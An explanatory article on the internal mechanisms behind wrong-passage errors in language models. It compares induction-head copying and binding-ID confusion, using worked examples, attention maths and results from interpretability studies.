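# Copying or mixed-up bindings: why language models answer with an entity from the wrong passage

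## Wrong-passage answers and the background needed to explain them

Large language models often work from text that someone puts in the prompt, such as search results, company records or a stack of reports. When several of those passages look alike, the model sometimes gives a name or a number that is in the text but belongs to something other than what the question asked about. A small invented case shows the error in its barest form. The prompt holds four passages:

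> The Corvin Institute was founded by Lind.
>
> The Dell Institute was founded by Moreau.
>
> The Farrow Institute was founded by Okafor.
>
> The Hale Institute was founded by Petrov.

The prompt then ends with an unfinished sentence, "The Farrow Institute was founded by", and the model continues with "Moreau". The right answer is Okafor; Moreau founded the Dell Institute.

This is a wrong-passage answer, meaning one that appears in the supplied text but belongs to a different entity from the one asked about. The institutes are the entities here, and the founders' names are the attributes the text assigns to them. The Farrow passage is the target passage because it holds the right answer. The other three are distractor passages, each with an answer of the same kind. All four follow one template, a sentence frame in which only the names change.

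### Errors that look similar from outside

If the model wrote "Castell", a name found nowhere in the prompt, the answer would be an invention. If the institute were real, the model might have learned the founder's name in training and might repeat it whatever the passages contain. Using fictional institutes mostly rules that out. In retrieval-augmented systems, a search component picks the passages before the model reads them. If the search misses the Farrow passage, the model may still answer "Moreau", and the output alone wouldn't show that the search was at fault. So to find out what goes wrong inside the model, researchers have to check the prompt as well as the answer and keep only the cases where the prompt contained the target passage.

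Error counts from working systems give a rough idea of how common each cause is. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sorted 832 wrong answers that their own system gave to English questions on finance, law and medicine. Their automatic classifier attributed 229 to missed retrieval, 34 to fabricated content and 4 to reliance on training knowledge. It labeled 178 as misinterpretation, which means misusing text the model had received; their example is an answer that mixes up facts about two defendants. That category is wider than wrong-passage answers, and the classifier matched human labels of the error type only 40.3% of the time, so the figures are rough. Still, when the team split the documents more sensibly and passed more text to the model, total errors fell to 534, while misinterpretations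 fell only to 164. Training knowledge can account for a larger share of errors in other settings. *ParamMute* (2025) reports that 11 of 50 manually checked wrong answers came from the model's training knowledge.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, print in full a wrong-passage answer from their question-answering system. The system was asked what year the author of *The First Blast of the Trumpet* died. The author is the Scottish reformer John Knox, who died in 1572, and the retrieved documents supported that date. They also described other men called John Knox, and the model answered 1790, the year a philanthropist of that name died. A second model, which checks the answers, labelled this an entity-binding error based on the text alone, without access to the first model's internals. Another trace shows a harmless retrieval failure, in which seven rounds of search never found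 the distance between Nashville and Clarksville and the system replied that the documents did not give it.

Stronger models make the error too. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on changing company records, includes a question about the value in a newly added row of a memo. The correct answer was 23, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the test, answered 34, a corrected interview count in the same memo.

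### How a name gets from a passage to the answer

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, take each name in the example to be one token. At every token position a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

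$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what that layer's feed-forward block adds. Researchers call these vectors and the other intermediate values of a run activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

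In the example, the final position is the last "by". Its starting vector contains nothing about founders, so to output "Okafor", the model has to move that name there from the third passage. Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately, so attention heads must do this. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information between positions as the basic job of a head and splits that job into two parts that researchers can study separately.

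The first part is matching. The head computes a query vector $q$ at the current position and a key vector $k$ at this position and every earlier one. It multiplies query and key together to get a score for each position, and then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weight $A_{t,s}$ is how much the head at position $t$ attends to position $s$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The second part is copying. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors with weights $A_{t,s}$, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$. In many heads, this raises the logit of whatever token the head attended to.

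A head can therefore copy perfectly and still copy the wrong name. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a head at the last "by" gives the four founders' names scores of 2.0 for Lind, 3.1 for Moreau, 3.0 for Okafor and 2.0 for Petrov, and gives every other token a negligible score. The weights are then 0.13, 0.39, 0.35 and 0.13. Moreau's score is only 0.1 higher than Okafor's, which is enough to make Moreau the largest part of what the head copies. If no other head corrects this, the model will probably output "Moreau".

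By the middle layers, the key at "Moreau" reflects the surrounding words as well as its own token, because earlier heads have already added information from them. The key may have scored higher because the query matched the wording before the name, or because it matched some stored sign of which institute the name goes with. The attention weights would look the same in both cases.

### Reading, swapping and removing activations

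Researchers use three other tools to go further. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. One could run a few thousand prompts like the example, record the residual stream at the last "by", and train a probe to tell which institute the question is about. High accuracy would mean that the information is available at that position, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this limit as well established.

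An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests for use. It replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on a different prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, set out the procedure in four steps, which carry over to the institutes like this:

1. Run the model on the four passages and keep all the activations. (Assume a run in which it gets the answer right.)
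2. Run it on a second set of passages, identical except that the Farrow Institute's founder is now Sato.
3. Go back to the first run and replace the activations at "Okafor" with those from "Sato", leaving the rest of the passages' activations alone.
4. Let the model complete the sentence and see which name comes out.

If the output changes to "Sato", the activations at that one position carry the name that the answer depends on. If it stays "Okafor", the model must be getting the name from somewhere else. Feng and Steinhardt hold the later activations of the passages fixed during the swap because they are testing what the stored information does, not how the model built it.

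What a swap can show depends on how the two prompts differ. Changing only a founder's name shows where the model stores the name, while changing the order of the passages could show whether order matters. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes how to use a swap to test an explanation. The researcher writes down the procedure the model supposedly follows, works out what that procedure would output after the swap, and counts how often the model's answer matches. Two explanations that predict the same answer on an ordinary prompt may predict different answers after a well-chosen swap.

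Ablation means switching off a component, usually an attention head, to see what the model does without it. Researchers do this by replacing the head's output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. A drop in performance suggests that the head was useful, but the absence of a drop is hard to interpret.

An attention head can look like the one that copies the answer, and respond to patching as that head would, without being necessary for the answer. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early and widely studied model, on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over a drink, and the text breaks off just before the name of the person who gets it, so the right next word is "Mary". Three heads attend strongly to the right name and tend to copy the names they attend to. Replacing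 any one of these heads' outputs with its output from a corrupted prompt lowered the model's preference for the right name, and did so more than patching any head outside the three. Yet when the team replaced all three heads' outputs with their averages, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, perhaps because other heads compensated.

### Two explanations for one wrong word

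The first explanation is induction copying. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies the token that followed it. "Institute was founded by" occurs in all four passages, so the head could copy from any of them. If this explanation is right, the model answers "Moreau" because the head copied accurately but from the wrong passage.

The second explanation is binding confusion. On this account, the model records which attribute belongs to which entity, for instance using what Feng and Steinhardt call binding IDs, abstract markers that an entity and its attribute share. The model outputs "Moreau" because the markers for Dell and Farrow are too similar, or because it looked up Dell's marker instead of Farrow's.

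Both accounts predict "Moreau", but they could explain "Lind" or "Petrov" just as easily, and neither gives any reason to expect "Castell". Only the third passage contains "Farrow Institute was founded by", so an induction head that matched one more word would find the right place. The copying account must therefore explain why the head matched a shorter string, and the binding account must explain why markers that usually work failed on this prompt.

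The two accounts also overlap, because both involve matching and copying. The name "Okafor" occurs only in the third passage, so even a model with perfect bindings needs attention heads to copy it from there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a form of retrieval called a lookback, in which the model matches a reference held at the question to its counterpart where the answer is stored, and then copies the answer. The accounts differ on whether the head matches on the repeated wording or on a marker of which things belong together.

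*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which GPT-4o had to find one fact hidden among sentences from a novel. The prompt also contained several decoys that gave other values in similar phrasing. The model was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. All six errors were decoy values from the prompt, so they were wrong-passage answers rather than inventions. As the team acknowledges, the outputs cannot establish what happened inside the model.

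How to reduce these errors depends on their cause. If induction copying causes them, rewording the passages so that they no longer share a template should help. Ghaffari and colleagues recommend varying record formats for a related reason. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records in a long prompt were unrelated filler, but 88.9% when all 300 records shared the target's template. Damping the copying heads might also help, but it could suppress right answers too, since the model must also get those from the text by some kind of copying.

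If binding confusion causes these errors, a fix should help the model separate entities more clearly. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) traced 29.9% of a model's errors to picking another entity of the same type, and tried training the model to rank the right entity above the others. *Noēsis* (2026), a retrieval system for small models, labels each value with its source file to prevent what its designers call cross-file confusion, and their comparison runs showed no attribution errors. But the labels also change the wording around each value, which gives an induction head a more distinctive string to match, so this result is consistent with either binding confusion or copying as the cause.

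## How induction heads copy a name from a passage

The copying explanation builds on the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for induction heads in 34 models of various sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

### The two-head circuit

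The circuit needs two heads in different layers. On the four institute passages they would work like this:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from every token to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "Okafor" then holds the name itself and a record that "by" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query at the final "by" from the word "by". It forms its keys from the records of preceding tokens. The query therefore matches the founders' names, because "by" came before each of them.
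3. The induction head copies the identity of whichever token it attends to, which raises that name's logit.

Without the record from step 1, the final "by" could only match the earlier "by"s, and the head would copy "by". Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in single-layer models because the matching head needs another head's output. If the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, so the circuit doesn't depend on which words usually go together, and it can copy the name of a fictional institute's founder as easily as that of a real one's.

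### One name for a circuit and a behaviour

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads by their mechanism, which they could trace through the weights of a tiny model. That is much harder in a large model, so Olsson and colleagues defined them by behaviour instead. A head qualifies if it does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, write the attention part as a score. For a random sequence of $L$ tokens that appears twice in a row, it is

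$$\text{InductionScore} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} A_{L+j,\;j+1}$$

Here $A_{L+j,\,j+1}$ is the attention from token $j$ of the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy. A score near 1 means that the head nearly always attends to that following token.

A high score doesn't show which mechanism a head uses. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the two-head circuit is only the simplest way to produce the behaviour, and that even in two-layer models these heads use more paths than the circuit includes. It also warns that a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may fall back on induction when given random tokens, which offer no other pattern to use. In GPT-2 small, two of the heads that copy the right name in the Mary-and-John sentences score in the top 10% for both matching and copying, but so do two earlier heads whose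 output only helps to steer the later ones.

Induction heads matter for how models use their prompts. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for this in small models, where removing the heads made the models much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later reported that removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores hurt performance on tasks that a model must learn from its prompt far more than removing the same number of random heads.

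The random-token test doesn't measure what a head does when four passages match equally well, which is the most important case for wrong-passage answers. In the test, nearly every token in the second copy has exactly one match in the first.

### Why one-token matching ends in a tie

All four founders' names carry the same record, "by", so the induction head gives all four the same score at the final "by". Call that score $s$, and suppose that every other token gets a negligible one. Each founder's share of the attention is then

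$$\frac{e^{s}}{4e^{s}} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The head adds an equal mix of Lind, Moreau, Okafor and Petrov, so something else must determine which name the model outputs. Contextual entrainment, a general boost to words that have appeared in the prompt, can't do this because it would boost all four names equally.

Only a match that reaches back to "Farrow", five tokens in all, can break the tie. Suppose the head manages this, and the longer match adds 2 to Okafor's score. Okafor's share becomes

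$$\frac{e^{s+2}}{e^{s+2}+3e^{s}} = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+3} \approx 0.71$$

and each of the other founders gets just under 10%. With $n$ passages and a bonus of $b$, the target's share is $e^{b}/(e^{b}+n-1)$. The same bonus of 2 therefore gives Okafor only 28% among 20 passages and 2.4% among 300. Okafor still gets about 7.4 times as much attention as any single distractor, so dilution alone doesn't make a wrong name win. But it does weaken the signal for the right name. And with 299 distractors, there are more chances for one of them to gain two points from somewhere else.

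One-token induction, then, cannot choose among passages that share a template. But in the test by Ghaffari and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 usually found the right record even when all 300 shared a template. A copying account therefore needs a selection step and an explanation of what that step matches on. A wrong-passage answer would then mean that the selection step failed.

One candidate is a longer literal match. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models with a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match more than one token. *Some common confusion about induction heads* cites experimental evidence for some matching of longer prefixes. Neither is evidence of a five-token match, but a deeper model could pass "Farrow" forward in stages, with one head moving it a few positions and another moving it further. If selection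 works this way, the model should make mistakes when the longer match is too weak to stand out, and changing the words between the institute and its founder should disrupt the match.

Another is approximate matching. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models may match tokens that are similar but not identical. This would let a head use a passage with slightly different wording, but the head would also partly match similar names that refer to something else. Suppose the Dell Institute were called the Farlow Institute, and the resemblance added 1.8 to Moreau's score while the exact match added 2 to Okafor's. Okafor would get 48% of the attention and Moreau 39%, so a small disturbance could reverse their order.

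Or earlier heads could write into each founder's name which institute it belongs to, and the induction head could match on that. This would solve the problem, but the head would then be matching on bindings, as in the rival account. Whether to call this induction over whole entities or a lookup of bindings is partly a matter of terminology.

Literal induction has trouble even with a single passage if the prompt ends with "Who founded the Farrow Institute? Answer:". The founder's name doesn't follow an earlier "Answer:", so the head has no earlier match to copy it from. Models routinely answer such questions, so they must have other ways of copying.

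### Copying a word without copying its tokens

Most real names span several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found that some heads copy one token at a time, while others copy the whole word or name. The researchers made prompts in which a random sequence appeared twice and a multi-token entity followed the first copy. They then took each head's output at the end of the second copy and patched it into a prompt where the first half held different tokens. Some heads raised the probability of the entity's second token, which was still two steps away. The researchers concluded that these heads carry the whole entity and named them concept induction heads. To find the heads that copy one token at a time, called token induction heads, they replaced the entity with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

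Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", token heads attend to the first piece and concept heads to the last, where a model tends to store the meaning of the whole word.

Ablation further separated token heads from concept heads. The team gave Llama-2-7b a list of ten words and the start of a matching list, which held translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Averaging out the top token heads ruined the copying of nonsense tokens but left translation intact, while averaging out the top concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because it could use the remaining heads. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it would normally have repeated, writing "my comments on his lines"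 for "my comments to his lines". Two of the other three models behaved much like Llama-2-7b, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

This matters when testing the copying explanation by ablation. If researchers removed only the token induction heads and the model still answered "Moreau", concept heads could have copied the name instead. But concept heads don't explain how the model picks a passage. The prompts Feucht and colleagues used to find them each had only one matching place.

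He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, found a similar split in Qwen3-8B. They put 100 famous names into five short prompts. In one, the model read that Orwell, for example, was a friend and then had to give the friend's name. The researchers first let only the position that produces the answer attend to the name, and blocked the other tokens in the prompt from doing so. Almost half the time, the model then gave the right person in the wrong tokens, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". When they instead blocked only the answer position from attending to the name, nearly all the answers were wrong, so the surrounding tokens don't seem to hold the name.

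In two of the five prompts, isolating the name from the surrounding tokens often produced worse errors. For example, when the model had to pick the person from a list of an apple, a mouse, Nobel and a flute, it answered "Mouse". In these two prompts, isolating the name had also weakened the answer position's own attention to it. When the researchers restored that attention, almost all the answers identified the right person again. So a model can output the wrong item from its prompt because too little attention reaches the right one. This differs from a wrong-passage answer, since each prompt contained only one person's name and the intervention caused the error. The famous names also limit the comparison, because a model can turn "Orwell" into "George" only if it has learned about George Orwell in training, which provides no such link for an invented founder.

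### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified what it calls retrieval heads using a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text. A head counts as copying an answer token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle as the model generates it. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the answer that it copies. The words before the answer don't have to match anything, so the score also applies to prompts that end in "Answer:". Models further trained for chat or longer texts used the same retrieval heads as the original model.

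The heads that do the copying change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B copied from the needle at a typical step, but 238 did so at least once. Switching off the heads active at each step hurt the model's performance far more than switching off the same number of the usual top retrieval heads. Disabling 20 active heads per step reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. An ablation with a fixed list of heads could therefore miss many of those that copied a particular name.

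These studies credit a head with retrieval only if the token it copies lies in the needle. If a head attends to "Moreau" in the Dell passage just as the model outputs "Moreau", it does the same thing as a retrieval head but scores zero because it copied from the wrong passage. To study wrong-passage answers, researchers would have to count copying from the distractor passages too.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, came closer to measuring how a model selects a passage. They scored heads by how much attention the tokens of the question pay to the documents that hold the answer:

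$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\;\sum_{u \in D^*} A^{h}_{t,u}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the right documents, and $A^h_{t,u}$ is head $h$'s attention from $t$ to $u$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 original retrieval heads. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 original ones hurt performance much less. Perhaps some heads find the passage and others copy from it. If so, the model could answer "Moreau" because a copying head works normally but copies from a passage that other heads wrongly selected.

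But a head can get a high query-focused score without distinguishing the right passage from the wrong ones. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) notes that the score doesn't penalize attention to irrelevant documents. A head that puts 40% of its attention on the Farrow passage and 39% on the Dell passage would outscore one that puts 30% and 2% on them, although the second head separates the passages far better. The paper proposes a contrastive score that rewards this separation.

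### Evidence from question answering

Experiments on question answering show that induction heads help models to give right answers. None of them shows copying causing a wrong-passage answer.

Kuleshova and colleagues tested induction heads on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. They selected correct answers during which the heads had been especially active, then replaced the outputs of the five heads with the highest induction scores with average values. This made the right answer less likely and the model less certain, and both effects were larger than when they did the same to five random heads. The result is causal evidence that the heads support correct answers, but it does not show what they do during wrong ones, because the researchers left those out.

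The same team did look at wrong answers in a separate comparison, without ablation. They measured how much of a head's attention stayed on a single position throughout an answer. A head that is copying a phrase moves along the passage token by token, while an idle head tends to stay on one position. Induction heads were idle more often during hallucinated answers than during answers based on the supplied text. The measure separated the two moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't rule out copying as a source of error, because hallucinated answers are mainly those that the text doesn't support. "Moreau" is in the text, so the heads could be fully active while copying it.

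Induction heads may not be the main heads that make a model follow the text it is given. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports disabling the heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time to see which mattered most for this. Only one of the top eight was among the ten strongest induction heads. The two with the largest effects ranked 188th and 333rd out of 336 by induction score. Someone who checks only the top induction heads could easily miss the source of a wrong-passage answer.

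*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares right and wrong answers from Llama-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining several passages, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each set. For each answer, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each token's activations contribute to later ones and to the output. Wrong answers had shallower graphs, with more of the influence concentrated in a few places. In a further study of 667 questions whose passages included distractors, the question in wrong answers had less influence on its own later processing and more on answer words that also appeared in the passages. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model matched the question to the text only superficially.

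That sounds a lot like a wrong match by an induction head, but the method can't show one because it holds the attention patterns fixed while tracing influence, which leaves out what determines where the model attends. The team also didn't separate wrong-passage answers from other errors, or single out induction heads. They did try changing the attention directly. In the lower layers, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the passages, and in the higher layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the model's own words. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This suggests that the balance of attention affects errors, but processing the question better could help a model either look up a binding or match a string.

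The most direct sign that wording affects where induction heads attend comes from *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026). Llama-2-7b was given sentences about someone who might study one subject in France or Spain, or another in Germany or France, and then had to complete the list "France or Spain or Germany or". In nine of the model's strongest induction heads, attention to the second "France" was highest when the countries came in the same order in the sentence and the list. It was much lower when the sentence ended with "France or Germany".

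The heads may have used more than the wording. In a separate experiment, the team patched activations from one "France" or the other into a later, ambiguous mention of the country. The model then became more likely to continue with the subject that went with that "France". The two identical tokens therefore carried different information about which subject they belonged with, and the induction heads could have matched on that as well as on word order. The researchers observed the heads' attention but did not remove the heads, and the model usually completed the list correctly. Whether a match on wording alone would have led it to the wrong country remains untested.

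## How binding IDs tie an entity to its attribute

If a model picks "Okafor" over the other founders without relying on repeated wording, something stored at "Okafor" must mark it as belonging with the Farrow Institute. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches the same abstract tag to both the institute and its founder, much as a cloakroom puts the same number on a coat and its ticket.

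### One marker for both halves of a pair

On this account, the model handles the four institute passages as follows:

1. It gives each pair a marker, the binding ID, according to its place in the text. Counting from zero, Corvin and Lind get marker 0, Dell and Moreau get 1, Farrow and Okafor get 2, and Hale and Petrov get 3.
2. At each institute's name, it stores the name and the marker.
3. At each founder's name, it does the same.
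4. When the prompt asks about the Farrow Institute, the model retrieves the founder whose marker matches Farrow's.

The activations at "Okafor" therefore hold "Okafor" and the binding ID 2, but nothing about Farrow. This differs from the earlier possibility that heads write the institute's name into each founder's activations.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model combines name and marker by simple addition:

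$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

$\Gamma_E(e,k)$ stands for the activations at entity $e$ with marker $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for those at attribute $a$. In the example, $f_E(\text{Farrow})$ identifies the institute and wouldn't change if the Farrow passage came first. The vector $b_E(2)$ is the marker, and would be the same for any other institute in third place. At the founder's name, $f_A(\text{Okafor})$ identifies the person and $b_A(2)$ is the marker.

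The vectors $b_E(2)$ and $b_A(2)$ don't have to be identical, as long as the model can tell that they go together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, express the match as a score:

$$s(k,k') = b_E(k)^{\top} H\, b_A(k')$$

Here $H$ is a matrix that they estimate from the model's behaviour. They hypothesize that the score is high only when $k = k'$. Attention heads could compute something like this, because an attention score is also a product of two vectors, each first multiplied by a learned matrix.

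### Moving names and moving positions

The main test used short texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by the same sentence about Bob and Thailand. The model then had to name the city where Bob lives. "Bangkok" isn't in the text, so the model can't copy the answer directly, although an attention head could copy "Thailand" and later layers could convert it to "Bangkok". Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b and texts with two entity-attribute pairs.

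The account predicts that researchers can replace one name's activations without changing the pairing, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. The earlier replacement of "Okafor" with "Sato" tests this. Sato was also third in its own prompt, so its activations carry marker 2, and the model should now name Sato as Farrow's founder. In the capitals task, LLaMA-30b behaved as predicted when the team replaced a person, a country, or both. When they replaced both, the model paired the new person with the new country. When asked about the original person, whose activations were gone, it gave all the countries nearly equal probabilities.

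The account also predicts position independence, meaning that the lookup follows the markers regardless of where the names appear. In LLaMA and Pythia models, position information enters only when an attention head compares queries with keys. The team could therefore make the activations at "Alice" appear to sit where "Bob" was without changing the activations themselves. They shifted the apparent positions of the two names step by step until the names had traded places. The answers hardly changed, although they should have switched if position determined the pairing.

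Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect. Whichever country appeared later became more probable, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each country's median score before picking the top answer. Their accuracies therefore measure whether the pairing can be recovered, which isn't quite the same as what the model would output. The bias might also contribute to wrong-passage answers by making the model favour a later passage when the decision is close.

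### Swapping the markers themselves

Every activation contains a name as well as a marker, so the researchers couldn't read a marker directly. They could estimate the difference between two markers. They subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out:

$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their markers without changing the names. If the prompt contained only the Dell and Farrow passages, such a swap would give "Moreau" Farrow's marker and "Okafor" Dell's. A question about the Farrow Institute should then produce "Moreau", the name from the wrong passage. Swapping the institutes' markers too should restore "Okafor".

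The results for LLaMA-30b match this prediction closely. The table gives the accuracy under the original pairing:

| Markers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above, so the effect depends on the vectors' direction and not just on disturbing the activations. The words of the prompt also stayed the same throughout, so a swap like this might help separate binding from copying.

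LLaMA-65b could also reason from the swapped pairs. In a harder task, it read that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that the person living in Paris likes tan, and had to name the colour Elizabeth likes. It answered 73% of questions about the first person correctly and 79% of those about the second. Swapping the markers on one side cut accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and swapping them on both sides brought it back to 71% and 77%.

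### Other tasks, other models and an exception

If the markers are abstract, those from one kind of text should work in another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt erased the differences between the markers in a capitals prompt with three pairs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added differences measured on the same task or on others. Differences from the capitals task itself raised accuracy to 0.88, and those from a version that named all the people before all the countries raised it to 0.87. Differences from sentences about people and the foods they like gave 0.80, and those from sentences about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Short biographies, in which the attribute was a whole sentence, gave only 0.47, compared with 0.31 for random vectors.

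The team found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps generally worked better in larger models. But these open models from 2023 are much weaker than current ones, and the texts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) revised this original account in *Mixing Mechanisms*, which tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. They found that looking up a pair by its place in the list becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, and that models also use other methods.

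The binding ID account also had an exception from the start. Feng and Steinhardt gave tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice task that listed the options before the question. One prompt listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and the model had to answer with the right letter. If the model used binding IDs, the activations at the end of "Negative" would hold only the word and binding ID 0, whichever letter stood in front. Copying them from a prompt that listed "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" therefore shouldn't change the answer. But copying the activations for the last piece of each option word and the space after it switched nearly all the answers.

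The model evidently stored the letter along with the option, which the researchers call direct binding. In the institutes example, the activations at "Okafor" would contain "Farrow" rather than a 2. The likely mistakes would also differ. The model should be most at risk of confusing two institutes when their names are similar, such as Farrow and Farlow, regardless of where their passages appear.

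### Markers that keep count

Nothing in the equations so far requires marker 2 to lie between markers 1 and 3, but Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that models store something like a count. Their texts each had seven pairs, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with an unfinished sentence like "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activations at the box's letter in this last sentence and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction arranged the boxes by their order in the text. They call a box's position in this order its ordering ID.

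They then pushed the activations at the final "Z" along that direction. One step made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", two or three steps gave "map", and four gave "string", skipping the coat in the fourth box. According to the researchers, answers repeat or get skipped because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. They found the same kind of direction in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama-family model fine-tuned on code.

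The finding that order determines the answer is compatible with position independence. Order determines which marker each pair gets while the model is reading the passages, and at the lookup the model uses the marker. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions only after the markers were in place, so the change hardly affected the answer.

Order in the list is also different from position in the text, which is measured in tokens. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths, such as "I see that", in front of the list. This shifted every token in the list without changing the order. The value along their direction still followed the order closely and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. Pushing activations along that direction also had similar effects when a long run of interjections separated the first pair from the rest.

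These results don't prove that the ordering ID and the binding ID are the same. When the team rewrote the sentences so that the objects and boxes were scattered, with no object in any box, the order of the objects and boxes was still strongly correlated along this direction, so the direction encodes order even when there is nothing to bind. The team also examined activations only in the question, not in the passages. However, Feng and colleagues found that in Tulu-2-13b, the part of the activations that carries bindings partly reflects order, so the two IDs at least overlap.

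### What happens when two markers are close

Feng and Steinhardt also tested how far apart two markers have to be. Using LLaMA-13b and two pairs, they gave both pairs the same marker, then added a chosen vector to each pair, built from the marker differences they had measured on texts with three pairs. When the two vectors were far apart, the model paired people and countries correctly again, even with combinations well outside the range of the original markers. When the vectors were close, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs.

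The matching score shows why. For a question about the Farrow Institute, Okafor's lead over Moreau is

$$s(2,2) - s(2,1) = b_E(2)^{\top} H \,\big[\,b_A(2) - b_A(1)\,\big]$$

As the two founders' markers move closer together, both the bracket and the lead shrink towards zero. The model can still identify Okafor and Moreau as founders, because that information is in the other part of their activations. But it has no good basis for choosing between them, so a small bias could make it answer with the founder from the wrong passage.

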